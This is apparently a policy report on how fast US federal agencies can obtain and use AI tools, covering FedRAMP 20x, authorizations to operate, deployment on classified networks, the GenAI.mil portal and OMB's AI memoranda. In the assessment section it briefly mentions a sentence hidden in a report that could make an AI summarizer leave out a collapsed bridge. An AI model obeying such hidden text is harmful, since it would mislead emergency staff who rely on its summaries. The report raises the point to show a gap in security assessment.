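| Customers of Amazon's government cloud (Terra and Luna only) | August 24 | 46 days |

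The one-day figure comes from OpenAI. An unnamed source gave Nextgov/FCW the date for HHS, the only agency whose date is public. Even if OpenAI's figure is too favorable, the models were in the federal ChatGPT service by August 4, less than four weeks after their release.

OpenAI could offer the models this quickly because FedRAMP had certified the ChatGPT service as a whole rather than each model in it. The old change process could have delayed them for months. The clearest benefit of the reforms for AI is that agencies already using a certified service can get a new model almost as soon as the public does. An agency that uses the same model through a different cloud may wait longer, as the Amazon date shows, and may not get the strongest version.

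Federal staff do not get every feature of a commercial release, however. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that can gather information from a user's other applications, on the day it released GPT-5.6 to the public. Three months later, in October 2026, the federal version of ChatGPT still offered only its chat mode, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*.

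The federal version also searches stored copies of web pages, which can be out of date. A duty officer following a flood or a spreading cyberattack could miss the last hour's news and would have to find it separately and paste it in. Perplexity's certified service searches the live web, so an agency with access to both could use Perplexity for recent news.

When an agency that already pays for the ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise switches to the federal version, OpenAI has to set up a new workspace and move the users and their conversations to it, because the existing workspace cannot be converted. The agency then has to configure the settings again.

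### What remains slow

FedRAMP 20x does not yet offer Class D, which is for the most sensitive unclassified data. A vendor that needs this class must still take the old path and find a sponsor. FedRAMP had hoped to start a Class D pilot by September 2026, but in mid-October it was still asking for public comments on the requirements. Under its July schedule, the class would become a regular option in early 2027.

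FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications on the old path on June 11, 2027. If further delays make Class D more than a few months late, new vendors may have no way to apply for it. In 2024, Representative Nancy Mace complained about a similar gap, saying the government had shut down one FedRAMP path before it had a replacement.

The lower classes are open, but few services hold certifications in them. Will reports that by early November 2026 FedRAMP had granted seven 20x certifications in Class A and one full certification in Class C. Another 12 services held pilot certifications in Class B, and about 14 held them in Class C. Nearly 100 other products, including some from Anthropic, were in the process, and many of their vendors may still be preparing their evidence.

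At a rate of eight full certifications in three months, certifying 100 products would take about three years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the program had only just opened. At FedRAMP's fiscal 2025 rate of 144 a year, it would take a little over eight months. A new applicant's wait depends mostly on which rate is closer to the actual pace, and on whether automated evidence lets the same staff review more services.

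FedRAMP certification does not have to delay a cloud contract. The Department of Veterans Affairs told vendors in July 2026 that they could win a contract without already having the certification, according to *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026).

After a service is certified, agencies must still grant it an ATO, and public data do not show how long that takes. FedRAMP's marketplace lists one agency authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and three for Perplexity. These counts may be too low, because FedRAMP has said that agencies already use the pilot-certified products widely but that it lacks the data to show this. It also stopped publishing figures on reuse in July 2026.

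Many agencies were not ready for the new process. In his December 2025 letter, Waterman told FedRAMP's board that most had missed a legal requirement to update their security policies, and he blamed his own program for not giving them a clear starting point. He promised sample policies and said his staff would review the evidence on the prioritized AI services with agencies' authorizing officials.

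## Authorization to operate, and the extra steps for classified networks

Carroll searched public records and the government's internal repositories for figures on how long an ATO usually takes, and found no benchmark for the whole process or for any stage of it. The people involved also measure from different starting points. A program manager counts from the day of the contract, an authorizing official's staff from the day they receive a complete package, and a vendor from the day someone explains the requirements. The same approval could take three months by the staff's count and eighteen by the program manager's.

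One of the few figures on timing comes from a cybersecurity firm that has done these assessments for several federal organizations since 2016. It surveyed 20 projects, which took up to 36 months. That is the longest case at one firm, and the typical wait could be much shorter. Carroll relies mainly on official documents and the experience of authorizing officials, program managers and vendors. Most of her evidence is military, but civilian agencies follow the same RMF steps under the same law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA).

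### Where the time goes

Before the military command from the earlier example can start the RMF for the emergency summarizer, the program manager has to find an authorizing official with the right legal authority and time to spare. The Defense Department's chief information officer delegates this authority to the military services and commands, which divide it by mission or technology. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, for areas such as aircraft, finance and logistics. A system that monitors buildings on an air base could fall under the official for civil engineering, the one for security forces, or both.

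No central directory lists these officials, so managers ask around. Some go "shopping" for an official who demands less paperwork. Even the right official may be too busy. According to Carroll, a program at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, faced a backlog of more than a year.

In the preparation step, the manager should learn what the official expects. But officials use different forms and tolerate different amounts of risk, and they often keep their instructions on internal websites that outsiders cannot open. Some mark blank forms as sensitive information. More than half of the projects in the firm's survey lost time waiting for credentials or access to such sites. For every project that took over a year, respondents cited unclear or inaccessible expectations as one of the causes.

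The next step, categorization, can create extra work. IL4 and IL5 both cover controlled unclassified information, but IL5 applies to national security systems and costs more to meet. Some guidance lets commanders decide whether a system falls into that category based on its importance to their mission, which they tend to rate highly. Moving from IL4 to IL5 halfway through is so disruptive that many managers choose IL5 from the start, even for a development copy that contains no real data.

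The manager then selects security controls from a catalog of more than 1,000. The National Institute of Standards and Technology intends agencies to choose those that suit the system, but a military system still typically needs several hundred. Some authorizing officials will sign once the most important controls are in place, while others want all of them first. The stricter officials hold out because they fear that a program will stop spending on security once it has its ATO, and refusing to sign is their only leverage.

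Putting the controls in place can be fairly quick if the vendor builds on a platform that the government has already authorized. Carroll estimates that such a platform can supply more than 80% of the required controls for software designed to run on it. The summarizer's vendor would then have to handle only the remaining controls, such as limits on who may load reports. But staff often have to copy the platform's security evidence into the new package by hand, because they lack permission to transfer it automatically. Vendors may also write static documents even when they have live data, because assessors are used to documents.

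An assessment can be anything from a phone call to a physical audit. Some assessors have asked cloud vendors for hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud service, and AI is even less familiar to them. An assessor could check who can log in to the summarizer and where it stores the reports, but never test whether a sentence hidden in a report can make it omit a collapsed bridge from its summary. Some of the usual paperwork may also be impossible to produce for an AI model, and engineers can spend weeks explaining why.

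The finished package then goes into the authorizing official's queue. These officials are often generals or senior civilians, and one may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff. If a document is missing, the package goes back to the vendor and then rejoins the queue, even if the system is secure. An ATO can last up to three years, but an official may limit it to one if the program has no guaranteed funding beyond the first year.

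The last step is monitoring. The government made continuous monitoring a formal requirement in 2014, but many officials look at a system again only when its ATO is about to expire.

Carroll estimates that a company seeking its first ATO spends a disproportionate share of the time on the early stages, from finding an official to selecting controls. She based this on practitioners' accounts, not a statistical sample. If she is right, getting the official to sign faster would save the command little time, because most of the delay would come before the package reached the official. For a program that already has an ATO, the main delays come when it needs approval for updates.

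### Why the process stays slow

FISMA makes agency heads and their chief information officers responsible for protecting information. At the Pentagon, a different executive oversees acquisition. The department separates the two jobs so that managers under pressure to deliver cannot overrule the people responsible for security. But this leaves nobody responsible for how long the whole process takes. Program managers blame slow reviews, authorizing officials blame incomplete packages, and vendors blame changing requirements.

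Authorizing officials are held responsible for breaches but not for delay, so asking for another document is always the safer choice for them. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for an ATO. This is one person's judgment about an unnamed case, but nobody routinely counts harm of this kind, while breaches are investigated.

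Many program offices give up on reciprocity and start a new package for a tool that another command has already assessed, although reusing the earlier assessment ought to save most of the work. Authorizing officials cannot search one another's repositories, so they may not know that an earlier assessment exists. If they find one, they need the first official's permission to open it, and then have to work out which parts apply to their own users and data. Some of this caution is sensible, since the same software can be riskier in a different mission, but officials also have little incentive to make the effort.

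Carroll illustrates this with a hypothetical drone system. An Army official rejects the Air Force's assessment, although soldiers would use the drones in much the same way as Air Force units. The program manager could appeal to the department's chief information officer but prepares a second package instead, because the unit needs the drones soon. A tool that has to reach many commands at once would face this problem repeatedly. In an emergency, the summarizer might work well at the first command but be unavailable at the next five.

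Earlier reforms made updates much faster for programs that already had an ATO but did little to make a first ATO easier to get. In 2018 the Air Force gave Kessel Run, one of its software units, a continuous ATO. This authorized the unit's process for building and testing software, so each update no longer needed a separate approval. In 2019 the Air Force added a fast track for applications on approved cloud platforms, and in 2024 the Pentagon published department-wide criteria for continuous ATOs.

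A continuous ATO also suits ordinary software better than AI. Automated tests can show that a code change has not opened a known security hole. But if the vendor replaces the summarizer's model, the summaries may get worse even though the surrounding code stays the same. To catch this, the tests would need sample reports with correct summaries, and someone would have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

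Congress has concentrated on getting agencies to reuse existing security assessments. A law for fiscal year 2023 required agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, but this covers only unclassified cloud services. The defense law for 2025 required the Pentagon to write a policy making officials accept security analysis that another part of the military had already approved. The 2026 law went further by requiring department-wide deadlines for ATOs, an appeal process for stalled approvals, written reasons for delays, and reports to Congress twice a year. Carroll considers the 2026 law the only reform that changes officials' incentives, because it makes them answer for delays. The reports could provide the missing data on how long approvals take, if they give start and end dates for first-time applicants.

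### Recent changes and the evidence for them

In 2025 the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, said she was "blowing up the RMF". That September the department announced a replacement for the RMF, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which emphasizes automation, continuous monitoring, a smaller set of critical controls, and reciprocity. Carroll finds that it addresses more of the causes of delay than any earlier reform, but in August 2026 she considered it too new to judge. She expects it to work best for cloud applications that fit the military's existing platforms. It does not seem to help a new company find an authorizing official.

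The Space Force has reportedly cut approval times from 3–18 months to weeks or days, but outsiders cannot check this claim. It may be accurate for some systems, but nearly all the dramatic figures that Carroll examined, such as "ATO in a day", came from programs that already had automated testing and a relationship with an authorizing official. Nobody can tell whether a first-time vendor would benefit as much without knowing how many of the Space Force's systems were new and when it began counting the approval time.

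The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which opened on October 23, 2026, lets vendors test their code before they have a contract, which is at least the right stage to start. They upload it to an isolated part of the Army's development platform, away from operational data. Mitchell reports that the Army plans to add frontier AI models to help combine the security findings and decide which flaws to fix first.

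But at launch, vendors could log in only with a Defense Department access card, which a company new to the military is unlikely to have. The Army intends to open the platform to the wider public through Login.gov, the government's general sign-in service. The Army had not published approval times when the project opened. A useful measurement would compare the total time from a vendor's first upload to soldiers' first lawful use with the time similar software took under the old process.

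New Pentagon software guidance, which took effect on September 8, 2026, encourages the military to use AI to write code and to reuse existing software (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Code written by AI must pass the same reviews and security tests as any other code, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to anything critical for security or safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.

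If the summarizer broke during an emergency, a military programmer could perhaps get a fix from an AI model in minutes. The programmer would have to use a tool approved for military code, and colleagues would still need to review and test the fix. The instruction may therefore speed up writing software more than approving it. Its precautions are sensible, but there is no evidence yet that it has shortened any ATO process.

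Civilian agencies have similar complaints. Nick Polk, who heads OMB's federal cybersecurity branch, told a conference in August 2026 that compliance work was still stopping agencies from getting advanced AI cyber defenses when they needed them, MeriTalk reported. Polk gave no figures, but he works for the office that writes many of the rules and has little reason to exaggerate the delays they cause. At the same event, Todd Hemmen, an FBI official, cited data from the security company Palo Alto Networks showing that in the fastest attacks, the time between an intruder's entry and the theft of data had fallen from days to minutes. Agencies could not approve a new defense that quickly, so they need such defenses running before an attack.

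Carroll recommends more radical changes. The government would publish each authorizing official's area and most important controls, and an ATO from one part of the military would be valid throughout it, except for systems such as nuclear command. AI agents would continuously attack approved systems to find weaknesses. She acknowledges that these agents could be wrong and that people might trust them too much. Collecting information about weaknesses in one place would also give spies an attractive target. Publishing the officials' areas is much less risky, and by her account would save the time managers now spend searching for the right official.

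### What a classified network adds

The Pentagon's classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so someone has to run a separate copy of the summarizer on computers inside them. The isolation also removes some useful features. The War Department promotes Gemini on its unclassified portal partly because Gemini can check its answers against Google Search, which it could not do directly from an isolated network. Someone would have to bring in news, weather data and maps from outside.

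The computers and the officer's terminal must be in rooms that security staff have inspected and approved. The strictest kind, for sensitive compartmented information, has controlled doors, alarms and protection against eavesdropping, and people leave their phones outside. The computer room also needs suitable AI chips, which were scarce on classified networks in 2025, and enough power and cooling to run them. A command that already has all this can start with the software, but others may wait for construction and equipment as well as the security review.

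Cloud companies reduce this burden by running separate regions for secret and top secret work. A vendor can put its product in one of these regions and inherit many of the security controls, but each region needs its own authorization. An Amazon employee told Carroll that long ATO reviews can delay newer and more secure designs in the classified regions. When that happens, sensitive data stays on older technology than the company's commercial customers use.

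Officials under the Director of National Intelligence's chief information officer grant the separate ATO for raw intelligence, and the Pentagon cannot. A few military officials hold authority from both. A program manager without one of these officials may not be able to access the internal networks where the intelligence agencies explain their process.

The intelligence agencies can be quicker than the military once a request reaches the right person. Carroll attributes this to flatter organizations, more uniform rules and shared computing services that everyone has to use. The delay comes mainly from repeating the work with different forms and controls. Congress's new deadlines do not cover the intelligence agencies' authorizing officials, so a summarizer that combined field reports with intercepted messages could still have to wait for their approval even if the Pentagon met every deadline.

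### Moving a model across the gap

A vendor also has to get the model itself onto the isolated network. The main part is the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, copying it would take a little over two hours:

10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

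Staff can move a model's files onto a classified network on an approved drive or through a guarded link that inspects each file, and the size of the files is not the main obstacle. Staff need to confirm that the files are exactly those the vendor released and contain no malicious code. They then install the software that runs the model, connect it to users' accounts, and test the system again on its new hardware. Testers have to give the model realistic tasks, because a virus scan cannot show how it will behave.

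Vendors also want a say in who can access the machines that run their models, because anyone who copied the weights could use the model without paying or remove its safeguards.

Repairs are also harder on a secret network. When an ordinary cloud service fails, the vendor's engineers can look at its logs within minutes. Logs on a secret network may contain secret information, so only cleared staff can read them. Other engineers have to reproduce the fault with invented data on an unclassified copy of the service, which needs its own ATO, and someone then transfers the corrected version to the secret network.

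An update repeats many of the same steps, but staff can reuse the room, the hardware and much of the evidence. A new version could plausibly follow the commercial release within days or weeks if there are cleared engineers, a practiced procedure and an official ready to decide. If any of these is missing, the update can take months. The Pentagon's target of 30 days from public release is therefore technically realistic, but only for a network where the earlier work is complete.

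### GenAI.mil and the long wait for ChatGPT

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, at IL5, with Google's Gemini as its only model. It added two newer versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, in April 2026, according to *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026).

OpenAI announced on February 9, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that a version of ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. In June one of its officials expected a launch in early July, but it came on August 31, more than 200 days after the announcement. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, arrived the same day. Pentagon officials had signed an agreement for Grok around the time the portal launched, more than eight months before it came into use.

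A former defense official described the preparation to Tucker as "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's shared networks, builds a separate environment for each model, which includes finding computing power, tracking users and their access rights, and compiling the data the model will use. The National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. OpenAI suggested that Northern Command, the military headquarters for North America, could use ChatGPT to work with FEMA on disaster response. ChatGPT was not available for this in June 2026, so an officer would have had to use Gemini.

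The portal still lacks some features of commercial services. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reports one official's estimate that 20 minutes with a paid AI service at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. GenAI.mil was not connected to the official's email, and other software could not call its models. The official also complained of being unable to build agents, although the department was training staff to build them and had said in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands. The official may have meant agents that can act in other programs. One person's estimate cannot establish the average time lost, but it suggests that the number of users overstates how much of the commercial technology they have.

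### Agreements and working systems on classified networks

In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). It ran there through a partnership with Palantir, whose Maven system commanders use to analyze intelligence and find targets. After a dispute over contract terms, the administration ordered Claude phased out within six months. OpenAI agreed at the end of February to put its models on the classified network, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

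The department began comparing replacements in early March with the help of 25 experienced users, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). On March 17 its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that even beginning the switch would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

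On May 1 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI at IL6 and IL7: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts, according to a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), but many people took the announcement to mean that all eight could now supply working models. The article itself described the companies' AI as approved for these networks.

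The department's announcement used the future tense and gave no dates. Its spokespersons did not answer when reporters asked whether all eight companies had full authorization, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. It is safer to read the agreements as permission to begin, with at least some of the companies still needing contracts, installation and ATOs.

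Officials also wanted to bring GenAI.mil itself to classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, mentioned plans for IL6 and IL7. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that Stanley, speaking at an Amazon event in mid-2026, still described higher classification levels as a future step. At the end of August, the department announced ChatGPT and Grok on the portal for IL5 only.

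The best evidence that the replacement systems work comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work that had used Claude had moved to other models, and that Maven had switched "months ago". Vincent also recorded him saying that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. A month later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy, but it would have been hard to invent a working replacement when so many military users could check the claim.

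| Supplier | Unclassified GenAI.mil (IL5) | Classified networks | Versions named in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini working since December 2025 | Agreement in May 2026, no confirmed deployment | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, on GenAI.mil only |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT working since August 31, 2026 | Working on Maven by September 2026 | None |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok working since August 31, 2026 | Working on Maven by September 2026 | None |
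| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, NVIDIA, Reflection | No model announced on the portal | Agreements in May 2026, no confirmed deployment of a new model | None |
| Anthropic | Claude never joined | Only frontier model in February 2026, replaced by October according to Palantir | None |

The military may be using models it has not publicly confirmed, since it has good reasons to keep some deployments secret. Intelligence agencies may also use models that the Pentagon does not. In May, for example, Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban.

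If Maven had switched to OpenAI's models by early July, the change took at most about four and a half months from the February agreement. ChatGPT took longer to reach GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal. The comparison is rough, but differences between the two systems may explain the gap. Maven already had its users, data connections and approved computers, and replacing Claude was a priority for the department's leaders. GenAI.mil had to serve up to three million people.

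Replacing the model in an existing system may therefore be the quickest way to get new AI onto a secret network. This would help the officer only if the command already used Maven or a similar system. The summarizer is a new product from a new vendor, so it would still need its own place on the network and its own ATO.

Nobody outside the government can tell how up to date the models on classified networks are. Michael spoke of "newer versions" of ChatGPT, which could mean models released a few weeks or six months earlier. Checking whether the Pentagon meets its 30-day target would require each model's name, its public release date and the date it became available on each network.

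## White House memoranda on how agencies may use AI

An ATO mainly covers a system's security. A secure system can still give bad advice about who should receive a benefit or be sent a rescue boat, so OMB has separate rules on what agencies may use AI for. It issued two memoranda in 2024 under President Biden, replaced both in April 2025 under President Trump, and added one on language models in December 2025. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) calls such documents "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures.

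### The rules of 2024

In 2024, OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It gave every agency 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer and required most to publish an inventory of their AI uses each year.

The strictest rules covered two kinds of AI. "Safety-impacting" AI could significantly affect things such as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. "Rights-impacting" AI could significantly affect a person's civil rights, opportunities or access to essential services. For both kinds, agencies had to test the AI in realistic conditions, assess its impact, get an independent review and monitor the results. Agencies were not supposed to use the AI if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

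Agencies using rights-impacting AI also had to check whether it worked worse for some demographic groups, consult affected communities, and notify people when it led to a decision against them.

Agencies had about eight months, until December 1, 2024, to put these safeguards in place or stop using the AI. OMB told them to enforce the rules, where possible, through existing procedures such as the ATO process, so a dispute about fairness could hold up a security approval.

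M-24-10 only recommended practices for buying AI, such as testing vendors' claims in the agency's own environment and avoiding dependence on one supplier. In September 2024, OMB issued M-24-18, which set requirements for managing risk and promoting competition in AI contracts. These applied to new solicitations only from late March 2025, less than two weeks before OMB replaced M-24-18, so they had little time to affect any purchase.

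### What changed in April 2025

The Trump administration's two memoranda kept much of the 2024 system, including the Chief AI Officers, the inventories and the independent reviews. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* makes the same point. The administration, however, presented the memoranda as a break with the past. In the announcement by the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

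| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest category | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| When OMB presumes that a listed use qualifies | The AI would control or significantly influence the outcome | The AI is a principal basis for the decision |
| Who can decide that a listed use does not qualify | Only the Chief AI Officer, who reports it to OMB within 30 days | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
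| Deadline for safeguards | December 1, 2024, with possible extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |
| Pilots with real users | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the Chief AI Officer |
| Tests for unequal performance across groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement |
| Right to choose a human instead | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable | Only in pilots, where possible |
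| Waivers | Chief AI Officer, who reports them to OMB within 30 days | The same |

An impact assessment must still cover effects on civil rights and any plans to prevent unlawful discrimination, and people harmed by an AI-enabled decision should still be able to get a human review when appropriate.

Several changes in M-25-21 could shorten approvals. OMB separated the acceptance of AI risk from the ATO, so the two reviews can happen at the same time. It told agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance. It also gave them until the end of 2025 to update their cybersecurity policies, including how they authorize AI systems.

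M-25-22, the new memorandum on buying AI, has applied to new solicitations and contract extensions since the end of September 2025. Agencies must judge early in a purchase whether the AI is likely to have high-impact uses. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's explicit consent. OMB also wants agencies to buy American AI as far as the law allows. The memorandum exempts common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

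OMB also planned an online repository where agencies would share contract terms, prices and other lessons. In April 2026, however, GAO found that the four agencies whose purchases it had examined were not systematically collecting such lessons, and that their policies did not require them to. An agency buying a crisis tool may therefore have to work out contract terms that another agency has already negotiated.

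### The "unbiased AI" memorandum

In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04 to carry out an executive order against "woke AI". Under its two principles, the language models that agencies buy should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be politically neutral unless a user asks for a particular viewpoint.

Every new solicitation or order for a language model must include terms on these principles. Agencies should add similar terms to existing contracts where feasible, at the latest before extending them. The vendor must provide its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased output. An agency can ask for more, such as bias test results, but OMB advises against demanding sensitive details like the model's weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum expires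 in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Most large AI companies already publish documents of this kind, so the basic requirements probably add little delay. A small company that builds on someone else's model could have more trouble. The summarizer's vendor, for example, might need information from the model's developer, which may not want to help. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum as too lenient because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies only weak scrutiny to existing contracts.

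### What governs national security systems

M-24-10, M-25-21, M-25-22 and the unbiased-AI memorandum all exempt national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the unbiased-AI rules to them where practicable. For these systems, OMB refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the intelligence community's Principles of AI Ethics, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

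The presidential memorandum of June 2026 also applies to national security agencies. DiMolfetta reports that it directs officials to look for ways AI could help, including in analyzing intelligence and detecting cyber threats, and forbids using AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans.

The exemption depends on the system as well as the agency. A Pentagon office that uses AI in an ordinary personnel system must still follow M-25-21, though the Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory. Intelligence agencies do not have to apply the high-impact safeguards to any of their systems.

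### Would a tool that ranks requests for rescue be high-impact?

Suppose a river floods a city and 4,000 people ask a federal emergency agency for help in one night. An AI tool ranks the requests by urgency, and ten dispatchers send out crews.

AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policies, contains OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. The list includes the safety-critical functions of emergency services and decisions on requests for critical federal services. Both seem to fit a system that ranks people for rescue, so the agency has to ask whether the ranking is a principal basis for deciding whom to rescue first.

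If the dispatchers simply work down the list, the use is almost certainly high-impact, because OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has proposed a more lenient test for AI in hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM thinks AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting it. The ranking tool would probably fail even this test, because ten dispatchers spending two minutes on each request would need more than 13 hours to read all 4,000, so they could not check the ranking before acting on it.

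A tool might fall outside the category if it only marked messages that mention medical equipment, and dispatchers read every request and set the order themselves. The marks could still significantly influence who gets help first, so the tool would probably have been presumed safety-impacting under the 2024 rules. Under the 2025 rules, an official could argue in writing that the marks are not a principal basis for the decision.

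If the ranking tool is high-impact, the agency has to do the following:

1. Test it before deployment, perhaps on requests from an earlier flood, including messages with spelling mistakes or no address.
2. Write an impact assessment that compares the tool with the current way of sorting requests.
3. Obtain the independent review and the signature accepting the risk.
4. Train the dispatchers, monitor the tool, and prepare a fallback, such as sorting requests by hand.
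5. Let people give feedback and, when appropriate, ask a person to reconsider a low ranking.

OMB sets no minimum time for these steps, so an agency with test data and reviewers ready could perhaps finish in a few weeks. The impact assessment has to consider the effects of not using the AI, so the agency can count the harm from delay. OMB encourages agencies to let the official responsible for the mission accept the risk, and that official has more reason to care about speed than an authorizing official does.

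Only the agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one of these requirements, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. The officer must explain in writing why applying the requirement to this tool in this situation would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. During a flood, it would be easier to justify skipping a formal appeals process than skipping all testing. OMB does not have to agree beforehand, so the officer could in principle grant a waiver the same day.

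The agency could also run a pilot in one district for two weeks. The Chief AI Officer would have to certify it, and the agency would still have to apply the safeguards where practicable. Neither a pilot nor a waiver under M-25-21 removes the need for an ATO.

### What the inventories show

The first Trump administration ordered agencies to list their AI uses in 2020, and Congress put the requirement into law in 2022. According to Brookings, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in their 2025 inventories, 69% more than the year before. Most of the uses whose stage is known were not yet fully deployed.

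Generative AI, which produces text or images, was at an even earlier stage in 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 282 such uses at 11 agencies, up from 32 in 2023. More than half were still at the idea, purchase or development stage.

Agencies classed 445 of their uses as high-impact in 2025, or about 12% of the total. In 2024 they had classed 351 as rights- or safety-impacting, or about 17%. Brookings matched some uses across the two years by name. Of those classed as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, agencies classed 175 as high-impact in 2025 and 32 as not high-impact. The 32 included tools that help sort threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

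The inventories have gaps. Agencies report on themselves, some are unsure what to include, and the inventories omit AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. They also count a small experiment and a nationwide system as one use each.

### Ignored rules or cautious agencies?

For more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses, the records lack at least one item of safeguard information. This could mean that agencies deploy AI without fully complying, and so that the rules cause little delay, but an agency may also have tested a tool without reporting it. The April 2026 deadline for documenting the new safeguards had also not yet passed, though this is a weaker excuse for older systems because M-24-10 had required similar testing and impact assessments by December 2024.

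The inventories also leave out tools that agencies abandoned or never proposed because staff feared the rules, so they cannot show how much delay the rules cause.

OPM's guidance of August 2026 is the best evidence that unclear rules make agencies wait. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had too often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. OPM concluded that most uses in writing job announcements, evaluating applicants and checking files before an offer are not high-impact. This evidence is limited because OPM wants agencies to use more AI, and FedScoop does not report how many projects this caution delayed. But OPM works with agencies on hiring, so it is well placed to notice the problem.

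Officials at 10 of 12 agencies told GAO that existing federal policy could be an obstacle to generative AI. This is weaker support because they were talking about federal policy in general, including privacy rules, and GAO did much of its research before April 2025.

Agencies have some reason to find the rules confusing. M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact when it is "a principal basis" for a decision, which allows a decision to have several such bases. In M-25-22, issued the same day, OMB states that it is using the same definition but describes the AI as "the primary basis", which suggests only one. Depending on how cautious they are, agency lawyers could classify nearly every useful tool as high-impact or exempt almost anything that leaves the final decision to a person.

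Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, worries about the bolder interpretation. He told FedScoop that OPM's guidance was generally a positive step, but that an AI summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job even if the agency does not have to apply the safeguards. He also pointed out that agencies may still use high-impact AI if they take precautions.

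Both explanations are probably true of different offices. Agencies determined to use a tool evidently do so despite incomplete records, and in an emergency they might rank rescue requests with a tool they had barely tested. More cautious agencies may never start, and might leave even a well-tested tool switched off in an emergency. OMB could reduce both risks by stating in advance which emergency tools are high-impact and what tests they need.

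## How long it takes to buy AI, and the faster routes

An agency may be unable to use even a fully tested and documented AI tool because it lacks funding or a contract for it. Getting both through the ordinary process can take longer than the security review.

### The ordinary sequence

Agencies plan their budgets about a year and a half ahead. In spring and summer, they decide what to request for the fiscal year that begins on October 1 of the following year. OMB reviews their requests in the autumn. The president sends a combined budget to Congress early the next year, and Congress has until October to pass it. Congress is often late, and agencies usually cannot start new programs with the temporary funding it passes in the meantime.

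If the emergency agency first sees the summarizer in January 2027, the budget for the year beginning that October will already be nearly complete. The agency's first regular chance to ask for money is therefore the following year's budget. That money would arrive in October 2028 at the earliest, 21 months after the agency saw the product. The agency doesn't have to wait if its existing budget covers this kind of software. Subscriptions for 50 duty officers might fit in that budget, but a new system for the whole agency probably would not.

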